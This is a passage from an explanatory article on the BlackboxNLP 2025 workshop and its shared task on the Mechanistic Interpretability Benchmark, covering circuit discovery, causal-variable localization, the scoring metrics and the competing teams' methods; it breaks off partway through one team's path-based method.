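# BlackboxNLP 2025 in Suzhou and its shared task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

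## The workshop in Suzhou and the ideas behind its contest

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on the inner workings of neural networks that process language. Its eighth edition took place in Suzhou, China, on 9 November 2025, alongside EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing (NLP). The organizers also ran a shared task, a contest in which teams test their methods on the same data with the same scoring. They based it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and others published in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In one track, teams looked for the parts of a language model that carry out a task, and in the other, they looked for where a model stores a given intermediate quantity.

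### Patching, circuits and causal variables

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that could come next. A transformer starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running vector that all later components take as input, so a head in layer 3 can directly affect a head in layer 9. The vectors that the model computes along the way are called activations.

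Staring at an activation is not much help, since it is only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Activation patching is more informative: replace the activation with the value it takes on another input, and see how the output changes. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model scores "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Now make Mary the giver, and the right answer becomes "John". The altered sentence is a counterfactual input, and the procedure goes like this:

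1. Run the model on the altered sentence and save the output of one attention head.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the scores of the two names with their scores in an untouched run.

In an invented example, "Mary" leads by 3 points on the original sentence and trails by 3 on the altered one. If the patch cuts the lead to 1, it has moved the output a third of the way from one sentence to the other. If the lead stays at 3, the head makes no difference by itself, though a second head may be performing the same function and compensating for it. The test also misses anything the two sentences share, so a head that helps the model predict that *some* name comes next would appear to have no effect.

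A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think carries out the task. They check it by patching everything outside it. If the model still rates "Mary" as more likely, the circuit is enough to perform the task. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the best-known example, for this kind of sentence, in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. They assigned roles to 26 of those heads. The website of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a later project on the same theme, credits them with path patching, which patches routes between components instead of whole components. The smallest such route is an edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another.

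In the second track, participants start from a human-readable account of the task and look for it in the model. To add 28 and 35 on paper, you add 8 and 5, write 3 and carry a 1 into the tens column. That carried 1 is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity on which the answer depends. A claim that the model stores it in a certain place can be tested with a patch, which copies the contents of that place from a run on 21 + 34, where nothing is carried, into the run on 28 + 35. If the place holds only the carry, the model should answer 53, the result of adding 28 and 35 without carrying the 1. An answer of 55 would mean that the patch had transferred the whole sum of 21 and 34. In practice, a variable is rarely stored in a few numbers of an activation that encode nothing else, so researchers first apply a featurizer, an invertible map into a space where the variable should be easier to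 isolate. They make the swap there and map the result back.

Both kinds of claim can be tested, but the tests were hard to compare. There is no list of a trained model's true circuits to check against, so researchers rely on patching results, which depend on many choices. A researcher can replace an activation with its counterfactual value, with zeros or with an average, and a circuit that looks good under one replacement may look poor under another. Circuit size also affects the result, because keeping more edges makes it easier to reproduce the model's behavior, and the whole model reproduces it perfectly. Even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges, too many to patch one by one on every task, so most methods estimate the effects, and each estimate introduces its own errors. If two papers also use different models and different sentences, readers can learn almost nothing from their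 numbers about which method is better. MIB uses the same models, tasks, counterfactual inputs and scoring metrics for every method.

### The workshop

The workshop series began in 2018 and has met every year since, alongside EMNLP each time except 2019, when it joined the ACL conference. The call for topics in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) extends beyond circuits to include probing (testing whether a linguistic property can be recovered from a model's activations), steering, memorization and opinion pieces. It also includes how to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which is a general form of the question the contest addresses.

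Seven people organized the 2025 edition: Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, Hanjie Chen of Rice University, Najoung Kim and Aaron Mueller of Boston University, Hosein Mohebbi of Tilburg University and Gabriele Sarti of the University of Groningen. Mueller also worked on the benchmark. The organizers accepted 57 of 99 submissions: 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and 3 shared-task papers. All three shared-task papers are about circuits.

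The proceedings and the programme date the workshop to Sunday 9 November. The website of BlackboxNLP (2025) still gives 10 November, but the date seems to be left over from planning, since it appears next to a notice that the programme is under construction.

### The keynotes

The workshop had two 45-minute invited talks. The proceedings list only the speakers' names and affiliations. The speakers' published work shows their research backgrounds but does not record what they said in Suzhou.

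Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University asked in his title whether interpretability could be "the Key to Breaking Through Scaling Law Limitations in Deep Learning". Scaling laws are the regular, diminishing improvements that come from more data, more computing power and larger models. Zhang's research describes a network through "interactions" between parts of its input. Let $v(T)$ be the network's output when it sees only the words in the set $T$ and a mask hides the others. The interaction of a set $S$ is then

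$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For the words "hot" and "dog", this is $v(\text{hot, dog})-v(\text{hot})-v(\text{dog})+v(\emptyset)$, which is what the pair contributes beyond the two words individually. Computing it doesn't require looking inside the network, whereas both tracks of the contest are about components and activations.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed interactions through training and sorted them by whether they generalize. Their paper, *Technical Report*, whose last author is Quanshi Zhang, reports three phases. In the first, the network mostly removes noisy interactions and learns simple ones that generalize. In the second and third, it learns increasingly complex interactions, which generalize less well. An earlier paper from the group, cited in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), had described two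 phases. He and colleagues say that learning non-generalizable interactions directly causes the gap between training loss and test loss.

For any function, including an untrained network, the interactions of all subsets add up to the output, so the sum is not evidence that the network computes in this way. The order in which interactions appear during training is an empirical finding, however, and it suggests a link to the keynote's title, because someone who could tell when a network had begun to learn mostly useless interactions might spend less on training it. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (2025), a journal paper from the same university, addresses whether interactions can support a "first-principles" explanation.

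Verna Dankers of McGill University gave the other keynote. Second-hand listings give its title as "Memorization: Myth or Mystery?". She had spoken on the subject to McGill's NLP reading group that July, and the abstract of that talk, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, sets out her view. Researchers used to treat memorization of training examples as a symptom of overfitting. They now also think it can help a model generalize, and they worry when a model memorizes examples it should not retain. Language requires both memorization and generalization, because the meaning of most phrases follows from their words but the meaning of an idiom does not.

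Part of Dankers's work places examples on a scale from memorized to generalized, using a measure called counterfactual memorization. Researchers train many models, some with a given example in the training data and some without it, and measure the difference in how well the two groups handle that example. A large difference means that a model gets the example right only if it has seen it. Dankers, Ivan Titov and Dieuwke Hupkes mapped five million translation examples on this scale.

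In a 2024 study closer to the contest's subject, she and Titov examined where in a network memorization happens. They applied four localization techniques to 12 classification tasks and found that memorization is gradual, spread over the layers, and different from task to task. This contradicts a common hypothesis that early layers learn general features and late layers memorize. If the finding holds more widely, some behaviours may have no compact location for a localization method to find.

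### The panel and the talks

A 45-minute panel followed lunch, described in the organizers' preface as a shared task roundtable. The printed programme names no participants. According to second-hand listings, Dana Arad moderated a discussion of how to evaluate interpretability methods, with Michael Hanna, Michal Golovanevsky, Nicolò Brunello and Mingyang Wang as panellists. Three of the five people listed had also entered the contest. Brunello and Wang each co-wrote an entry, and Arad co-wrote the third with Belinkov, a fellow organizer.

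Three papers got oral presentations, and their abstracts are on the workshop's proceedings page (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Nadav Shani and Ali Basirat tested the idea that a multilingual model processes other languages by internally translating them into the language most common in its training data. They used mixtures of Gaussian distributions to model the regions that different languages occupy in the model's intermediate layers. They found only weak signs of a dominant language, in the middle layers and for a fraction of tokens. They think a combination of shared and language-specific regions fits better.

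Kentaro Ozeki and colleagues compared how language models reason about obligation and permission with how they reason about certainty and possibility. The two kinds of reasoning share a formal structure. For example, "must not" rules out "may" whether the subject is what Ann is allowed to do or what she has probably done. The models mostly followed valid patterns, but they were inconsistent on certain kinds of normative reasoning and had biases like those psychologists find in people. The study tested the models' behaviour and did not examine their internals.

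The third oral paper has probably been the most practically useful to other researchers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for finding circuits made of features instead of heads and MLPs. A feature is a unit that responds to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Texas. Single neurons in an MLP tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the library relies on transcoders, which are substitute networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output with a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several later layers, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

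The description on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists three functions, which also make up the usual order of work:

- *Attribution.* For one prompt, the library computes the direct effect of each active feature and each input token on every other feature and on the output scores. The result is a graph. It includes "error nodes", which stand for whatever part of the MLPs' output the transcoders fail to reproduce.
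- *Visualization.* The user opens the graph in a browser, prunes it, groups features and labels them.
- *Intervention.* The user sets features to new values and checks whether the output changes as the graph would predict.

Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, the AI company where the method comes from, shows why the last step matters. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers "Austin", and the graph runs from Dallas through Texas features to Austin. At this point, the graph is only a plausible explanation. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones and the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is much better evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital.

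Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library as Anthropic Fellows, with Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen as mentors. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and inspect such graphs without writing code. Large error nodes mean that a graph leaves out much of the computation. The original method also holds fixed where each attention head attends, so the graph does not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. Later, on Neuronpedia's blog, Hanna and two others announced an extension that deals with attention (Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

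The contest scored circuits numerically, without anyone having to interpret them. Each circuit was a subset of the model's own connections, meant to work across a whole dataset. A feature graph, by contrast, describes a single prompt using parts that substitute for the model's own, and a person then has to interpret it.

The remaining full papers appeared as posters, and one of them complicates the addition example. Tanja Baeumel, Josef van Genabith and Simon Ostermann studied why language models make mistakes when adding. A model writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the right. The models they studied looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which carries only if the units do, and looking one digit ahead doesn't show whether they do. The models failed in such cases. Searching a model like this for "the carry" would mean looking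 for a quantity it doesn't properly compute, so a low score would reflect a wrong hypothesis rather than a flaw in the search method.

### The 2026 edition

The organizers set the ninth workshop for 28 October 2026 in Budapest, again alongside EMNLP. Kim had left the organizing team, and Martin Tutek and Nils Feldhus had joined it (BlackboxNLP, 2026). After asking for new methods in the Suzhou contest, the organizers announced a Reproducibility Challenge for Budapest, which asked participants to re-examine published results.

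One of their reasons was that standard methods, including probes and causal analysis, had given plausible explanations of networks with random weights, according to work cited in the challenge's description (BlackboxNLP, 2026). Such networks have learned nothing for an explanation to describe. The call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2026) adds the problem of "interpretability illusions", patterns that seem general but may hold only for one dataset or one model. The workshop also opened a special track for papers of up to six pages on reproducing known results, and asked for random baselines and effect sizes.

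Participants in the challenge could take a published paper and strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones produce the gains, test the method on other models and tasks, or change how the paper measures success. Submissions were due at the end of July. The organizers said they welcomed negative results, and that such narrow work is often hard to publish.

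## What the benchmark asks of a method and how it scores the result

A submission to MIB is a claim about a language model that a program can check by patching. The claim is a set of edges in the circuit track, and a location in the model together with a featurizer in the causal variable track. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues set out the rules in *MIB* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

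### Tasks and models

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours | the letter next to "brown" |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | "How does a tiger get stripes?", with four lettered answers | the letter next to "from its parents" |
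| RAVEL (causal variables only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe |

Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added MCQA and ARC because few people had studied them, so methods were less likely to be tuned to them. An MCQA question contains its own answer, so the model only has to handle the format. The dataset has only 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. ARC has the same format but requires knowledge of school science, and it is divided into Easy and Challenge parts.

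Every input has fixed counterfactuals, which partly define the task. For IOI, the circuit track replaces the second "John" with a new name, such as "Bob". The altered sentence no longer favours Mary over John, so patching removes the information about which name was repeated. If the counterfactual replaced Mary with a random name instead, the task would be to favour Mary over a name absent from the original sentence, which a model could do without detecting the repetition.

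The four language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Looking for the circuit behind a task makes little sense if the model can't do the task, and GPT-2 Small gets 92% on IOI but only 6% on MCQA. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off as 75% accuracy. The circuit track has eleven model-task pairs. Only Llama is tested on arithmetic in that track, partly because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits.

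Mueller and colleagues mention five models in their abstract but list only these four in the text. The fifth is presumably a small transformer that they trained, following an earlier project, InterpBench, to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen beforehand. It has six layers with four heads each. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can grade a method directly. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it.

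The best method reached 0.81 on this model, and random scores got 0.44. Patching each edge individually, the exact procedure that the faster methods approximate, got 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the low score. They also note that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many together, a weakness the fast approximations share. Arad and colleagues give no score on this model for any contest entry, so the contest results rest on models whose true circuits are unknown.

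### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, the program patches everything outside it with counterfactual values and measures how strongly the model still prefers the correct answer. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer that the counterfactual calls for. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the other order, but that flips the sign of every $m$ and leaves the result below unchanged. The IOI counterfactual has no correct answer, so there the comparison is presumably between the two names in the original sentence.) Faithfulness is then

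$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component patched. A circuit that does no better than the empty one gets 0, and one that matches the full model's preference gets 1.

Suppose the correct answer leads the other answer by 4 points in the full model, so $m(\mathcal{N})=4$. With everything patched, the model in effect answers the counterfactual question, and the other answer leads by 2, so $m(\emptyset)=-2$. A circuit in which the correct answer leads by 2.5 scores $(2.5+2)/(4+2)=0.75$, and one in which it leads by 7 scores $(7+2)/(4+2)=1.5$.

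A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the correct answer, such as the "negative name mover" heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

Whether 1.5 is a good result depends on what the circuit is for. It is good if you want the parts that help the model get the answer right. If you want to know how the model actually arrives at its preference, the circuit at 0.75 is the closer match, since it misses 1 by 0.25 and the other misses by 0.5. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier work ran these two aims together under the name of faithfulness. They use a separate metric for each:

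$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \left|1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right|dk.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.75 at every size would have a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a better CPR, 1.5, but a worse CMD, 0.5.

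CPR has no fixed maximum. A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1, but one baseline scored 3.20 for Gemma on IOI because its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than Gemma does.

The two metrics also usually score different circuits, because Mueller and colleagues select edges differently for each. Most methods give each edge a score, positive if the edge helps and negative if it hurts. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, because a faithful copy needs the harmful edges as well.

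Some methods select whole components instead of edges. To compare circuit sizes across methods, MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only an eighth of the numbers in a component's output, each of those edges counts as an eighth of an edge. This puts methods that select components at a disadvantage, since a single head can use up much of a small circuit's edge budget.

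### How much the large circuits count

The program can't measure faithfulness at every circuit size, so it measures nine circuits, limited to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges respectively. The full model is a tenth point, where $f$ is 1 by definition. The program joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area.

The size axis in this calculation is linear, although the diagram in the MIB paper draws it on a logarithmic scale. Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 for random circuits in GPT-2 Small on IOI, which is consistent with a linear axis. If random circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%, and the line then rises straight to 1 at the full model, the area under it is a triangle half a unit wide and one unit high, or 0.25, and the area between it and 1 is 0.75. On a logarithmic axis starting at 0.1%, the CPR would be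 about 0.05.

The weight of each circuit follows from the spacing of the points:

| Circuit size | Approximate weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% (six circuits) | 7% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| Full model (always 1) | 25% |

The 50% circuit counts for more in the score than the other eight circuits combined. Mueller and colleagues designed the metrics to reward both small size and faithfulness, but they reward small size only weakly. Suppose one method matches the model perfectly with 0.1% of its edges, while another recovers nothing until it has 10% and is perfect from there on. The second method needs a hundred times as many edges but scores only about 0.07 worse on either metric. Even in GPT-2 Small, a 50% circuit has more than ten thousand edges, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

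Very low CMD scores need the same care. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges or below, and everything from 5% up, would score about 0.03. Several of the best methods score around 0.03 on IOI. They may well do better than that hypothetical method at small sizes, but you can't tell from the CMD alone.

Before the contest, Mueller and colleagues compared the common methods on these metrics. The best were attribution methods, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients, and mask optimization, which trains an adjustable switch on every edge and turns off as many as it can without changing the output. A version of EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a fast attribution method, was strongest on average. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it had a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85. Mask optimization matched that CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models.

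Circuits found with counterfactual patching also scored higher than those found by replacing activations with averages. This isn't surprising, because the scoring program uses counterfactual patching too.

### Scoring a causal variable

In the other track, participants submit a featurizer, its inverse, the features that are supposed to hold the variable, and code that picks the token position. The program makes the same swap in the human-readable account of the task and in the language model, then checks whether the two outputs agree. For the carried 1, take 13 + 25 as the base input and 17 + 28 as the counterfactual:

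1. Work through 17 + 28 in the account. The units add up to 15, so the carry is 1.
2. Work through 13 + 25, but set the carry to 1. The units digit is still 8, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the output is 48.
3. Run the language model on 17 + 28 and save the features that are supposed to hold the carry.
4. Run the language model on 13 + 25 with those features overwritten. If it answers 48, the pair counts as a success.

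Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that succeed. Mueller and colleagues leave out examples that the model gets wrong without any intervention. For IOI, the account predicts the gap between the two names' scores, and the metric is instead the squared error of that prediction.

The worked pair cannot distinguish a patch that changes the carry from one that copies the finished tens digit of the second answer, 45. Both sums add tens digits of 1 and 2, so either patch would produce 48. A better counterfactual is 57 + 28, where the carry is still 1 and the expected answer is still 48, but copying the tens digit of 85 would give 88.

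In Llama, Mueller and colleagues found that the middle layers seemed to contain the carry when they tested pairs that differed only in the carry. The effect disappeared on random pairs, and they concluded that they had probably found the tens digit of the answer. The benchmark uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair. No baseline did well on this mix. The best layer in Llama reached 65%, and Gemma was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these featurizers can't isolate.

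Multiple choice worked much better. In the account of that task, the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has the options A, B, C and D with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual has E, Z, F and L with the third correct. Swapping the position should make the model answer "C", the third letter in the base question, while swapping the letter should make it answer "F", so a patch that moves both together can't pass both tests.

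RAVEL applies the same idea to facts about cities. Swapping the features for a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not the answer about its language. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another. Copying the whole activation, which transfers every attribute, succeeded in roughly half the cases.

Mueller and colleagues report both the average over layers and the result for the best layer. The average is often more informative, because the model has already computed its answer by the last token of the last layer, and copying the whole activation there is certain to transfer the letter. In Gemma on MCQA, copying the whole activation scored 100% for the letter at its best layer but averaged 61% over layers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation using the account as supervision,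 scored 97% at its best layer and averaged 95%.

DAS did best overall in the comparison before the contest. It is the only baseline that learns its features from the account, so Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised. Their more interesting result is on sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to re-express an activation as a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Many researchers had hoped that these features would correspond to human concepts.

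The comparison used the same training procedure to select useful sparse autoencoder features and useful neurons, which are the individual numbers in the activation. The features did no better than the neurons. For the answer's position in Gemma on MCQA, features averaged 51%, neurons 63% and DAS 77%. Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of these methods exhaustively, so the exact gaps could change.

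### How the contest ran

The organizers published the call for submissions, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), on 14 May 2025. Results were due on 1 August and technical reports of up to four pages on 8 August. Teams could enter a subset of models and tasks. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), who entered the circuit track, lists three mandatory combinations: GPT-2 Small on IOI, Qwen on IOI and Qwen on MCQA. These need the least compute and leave out the two largest models.

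Participants developed their methods on public data and uploaded the results, which the organizers scored on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit can't succeed by depending on particular names. A team could submit twice a week. Over the eleven weeks between the call and the deadline, that would let it see its private scores about twenty times, enough for some indirect tuning.

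Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for circuits:

- Philipp Mondorf and colleagues at LMU Munich combined the edge scores of several existing methods.
- Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues at the Technion worked on how to choose edges once they have scores.
- Nicolò Brunello and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges.
- Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, also at LMU Munich, made the only entry for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS.

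Eight of the nine people on each Munich paper are also on the other, so the contest drew on three largely separate groups.

Arad and Belinkov, the two workshop organizers on the Technion team, also worked on MIB and co-wrote the findings paper, which assesses their team's entry along with the others. The private test set is the main safeguard, because a fixed program computes the official scores and judges' preferences don't affect them. It offers less protection here because Arad and Nikankin helped create the benchmark's datasets, according to Mueller and colleagues. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) say in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that they chose their settings on the public validation sets, and they have released their code.

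In the findings paper, Arad and colleagues present all their circuit results as private test scores, but the baseline figures match the ones that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. This flaw affects every team's comparison with the baselines. For EAP-IG on IOI in Qwen, the CPR is 1.63 on the public set and 1.73 on the private one, so an entry's lead over that baseline can look 0.1 larger than it was.

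Arad and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear winner" in the circuit track, because the best method seemed to depend on the metric.

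## Finding circuits: three entries and their results

Most methods for finding a circuit score every edge for its importance to the task, then use the scores to decide which edges to keep. The Munich and Milan teams worked on the scoring, and the Technion team worked on the selection.

### Estimating the effect of every edge

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it and see how the output changes. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all this way takes that many runs for a single sentence. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

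A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ therefore shifts $v$'s input by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the original sentence and $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual. The gradient gives the sensitivity of the loss $L$ to a small shift in $v$'s input, and EAP multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L.$$

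Here $L$ is the negative of the model's preference for the correct answer. A positive score means that patching the edge should lower that preference, so the edge helps the model answer correctly.

This works only if the gradient stays roughly the same throughout the shift. For example, a hypothetical component $v$ might add its input to the correct answer's lead, up to a maximum of 1. Its input is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, and the edge from $u$ accounts for the whole difference. Patching the edge cuts the lead by 1. But at an input of 3, $v$ has already reached its maximum and the gradient is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

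Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, an older technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, uses five blends, which in the example would give $v$ inputs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient has size 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying by the shift of 3 gives an estimate of 0.6, which is much closer than 0 to the true effect of 1. More blends would bring it closer still.

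The contest papers call this version EAP-IG-inputs because it blends the vectors that enter the first layer. A slower variant, EAP-IG-activations, blends the outputs of components inside the model.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On every task, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores, and EAP scores had a lower one. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left once the researchers removed the disconnected parts. But on indirect object identification (IOI), EAP-IG, the contest's strongest baseline, levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, as did EAP, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

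### Munich: combining several scores

Mondorf and colleagues reasoned that different methods may be biased towards different parts of a model, so a combination could be more reliable than any one of them. They submitted three versions.

The parallel ensemble gives each edge the average of its scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The team found that this worked better than taking the maximum, which roughly keeps an edge if any method gives it a high score, or the minimum, which keeps it only if all three do.

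The sequential ensemble uses edge pruning, a slower method that trains an adjustable switch on every edge. Instead of starting the switches from scratch, the team set them with EAP-IG:

1. Take the size of each edge's EAP-IG-inputs score, ignoring its sign, and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Convert the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, so that training starts with about 10% of the edges in GPT-2 or 5% in Qwen.
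3. Train the switches for 1,000 steps.
4. Restore the signs. A switch runs from 0 to 1, so it shows how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts. The sign comes either from the original EAP-IG score or from the gradient with respect to the switch.

The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. Averaging the three EAP variants makes sense because they estimate the same quantity, but edge pruning's score is a switch setting, which is a different kind of number. Mondorf and colleagues describe restoring its sign but don't mention rescaling it, so it is hard to tell how much edge pruning contributes to the average. They acknowledge that equal weights are naive.

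They tuned edge pruning on the validation data by minimizing CMD minus CPR. CPR is higher for circuits that strongly favour the correct answer, while CMD measures any departure from the full model. CMD was already down to a few hundredths and could barely improve, but CPR could rise by several tenths, which probably pushed the method towards CPR.

### Technion: choosing the edges

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but tried three changes to how they selected edges from them. The usual greedy procedure starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into components already in the circuit.

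**Bootstrapping.** An edge can look helpful on some examples and harmful on others. The team drew ten random resamples of the training data and scored every edge on each. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges changed sign between resamples, and in Qwen on multiple choice (MCQA) 6.5% did. The filter computes

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores, and keeps the edge only if the whole interval is on one side of a threshold. This is more lenient than it looks. The spread across resamples is already an estimate of the score's uncertainty, and dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide as a standard 95% interval. An edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets an interval from 0.008 to 0.032 and would pass a threshold near zero. The standard interval would run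 from −0.019 to 0.059 and include zero.

**A minimum share of positive edges.** Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores, as the benchmark does for CMD, can fill a small circuit with harmful edges. The team reserved part of the circuit for helpful edges, which have positive scores. For a circuit of 100 edges and a share of 0.6, the method first adds the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores.

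**Integer linear programming** chooses all the edges at once, whereas a greedy search can miss a valuable group of edges if the only route to it from the output is a weak edge. The method maximizes the total score within the edge limit and requires every component in the circuit except the input and output to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

The program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but the resulting circuits were barely more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores must differ considerably from the edges' true importance. If they are right, a better optimizer won't help much until someone improves the scores.

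The team combined the program with the minimum share for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. On the public test sets, each combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six settings, mostly by small margins. GPT-2's CMD on IOI fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The largest gain was in Qwen's CPR on IOI, which rose from 2.27 to 2.51.

In the validation results, bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six settings but worsened CMD in four of them, in one case from 0.03 to 0.28. Adding the minimum share to the program left CMD unchanged to four decimal places in four settings and improved it in the other two, both with Gemma.

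The Technion team's recipe for CMD did not filter out edges with inconsistent effects, although Arad and colleagues suggest in the findings paper that removing such edges helped the entry do well on CMD. In the validation tests, adding the filter worsened CMD in the three settings with GPT-2 or Qwen and improved it in the three with Gemma.

### Milan: following one path at a time

Suppose you patch the edge from $u$ to $v$. The output of $v$ changes, and the change spreads along every route from $v$ to the end of the model. The edge's score therefore mixes the effects of many paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measured one complete path at a time, from the input to the output. (IPE stands for "isolating path effects".)

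For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, let $f_a$ be the function that $a$ computes, $x_a$ its normal input and $x'_a$ its input on the counterfactual. The method passes a change $\Delta$ along the path:

$$\Delta_a=f_a(x'_a)-f_a(x_a),\quad \Delta_b=f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b),\quad \Delta_c=f_c(x_c+\Delta_b)-f_c(x_c).$$

It then adds $\Delta_c$ to the model's final vector and measures the effect on the answer. With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose the counterfactual lowers $a$'s output from 4 to 1, so $\Delta_a=-3$. Component $b$ normally receives 10 and outputs whatever exceeds 8. Its input drops to 7 and its output falls from 2 to 0, so $\Delta_b=-2$. Component $c$ triples its input, which drops from 5 to 3, so $\Delta_c=-6$. The method isolates the path by keeping $b$'s old output of 2 as the input to any other component that reads from $b$.

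Each test is cheap because only the components on the path have to run again. The difficulty is the number of paths, which grows exponentially with depth. The team searched backwards from the output:

1. Test each component that could come last on a path.
2. Drop those whose effect is below a threshold.
3. Extend the rest by one component towards the input, and test again.
4. Store a path once it reaches the input.

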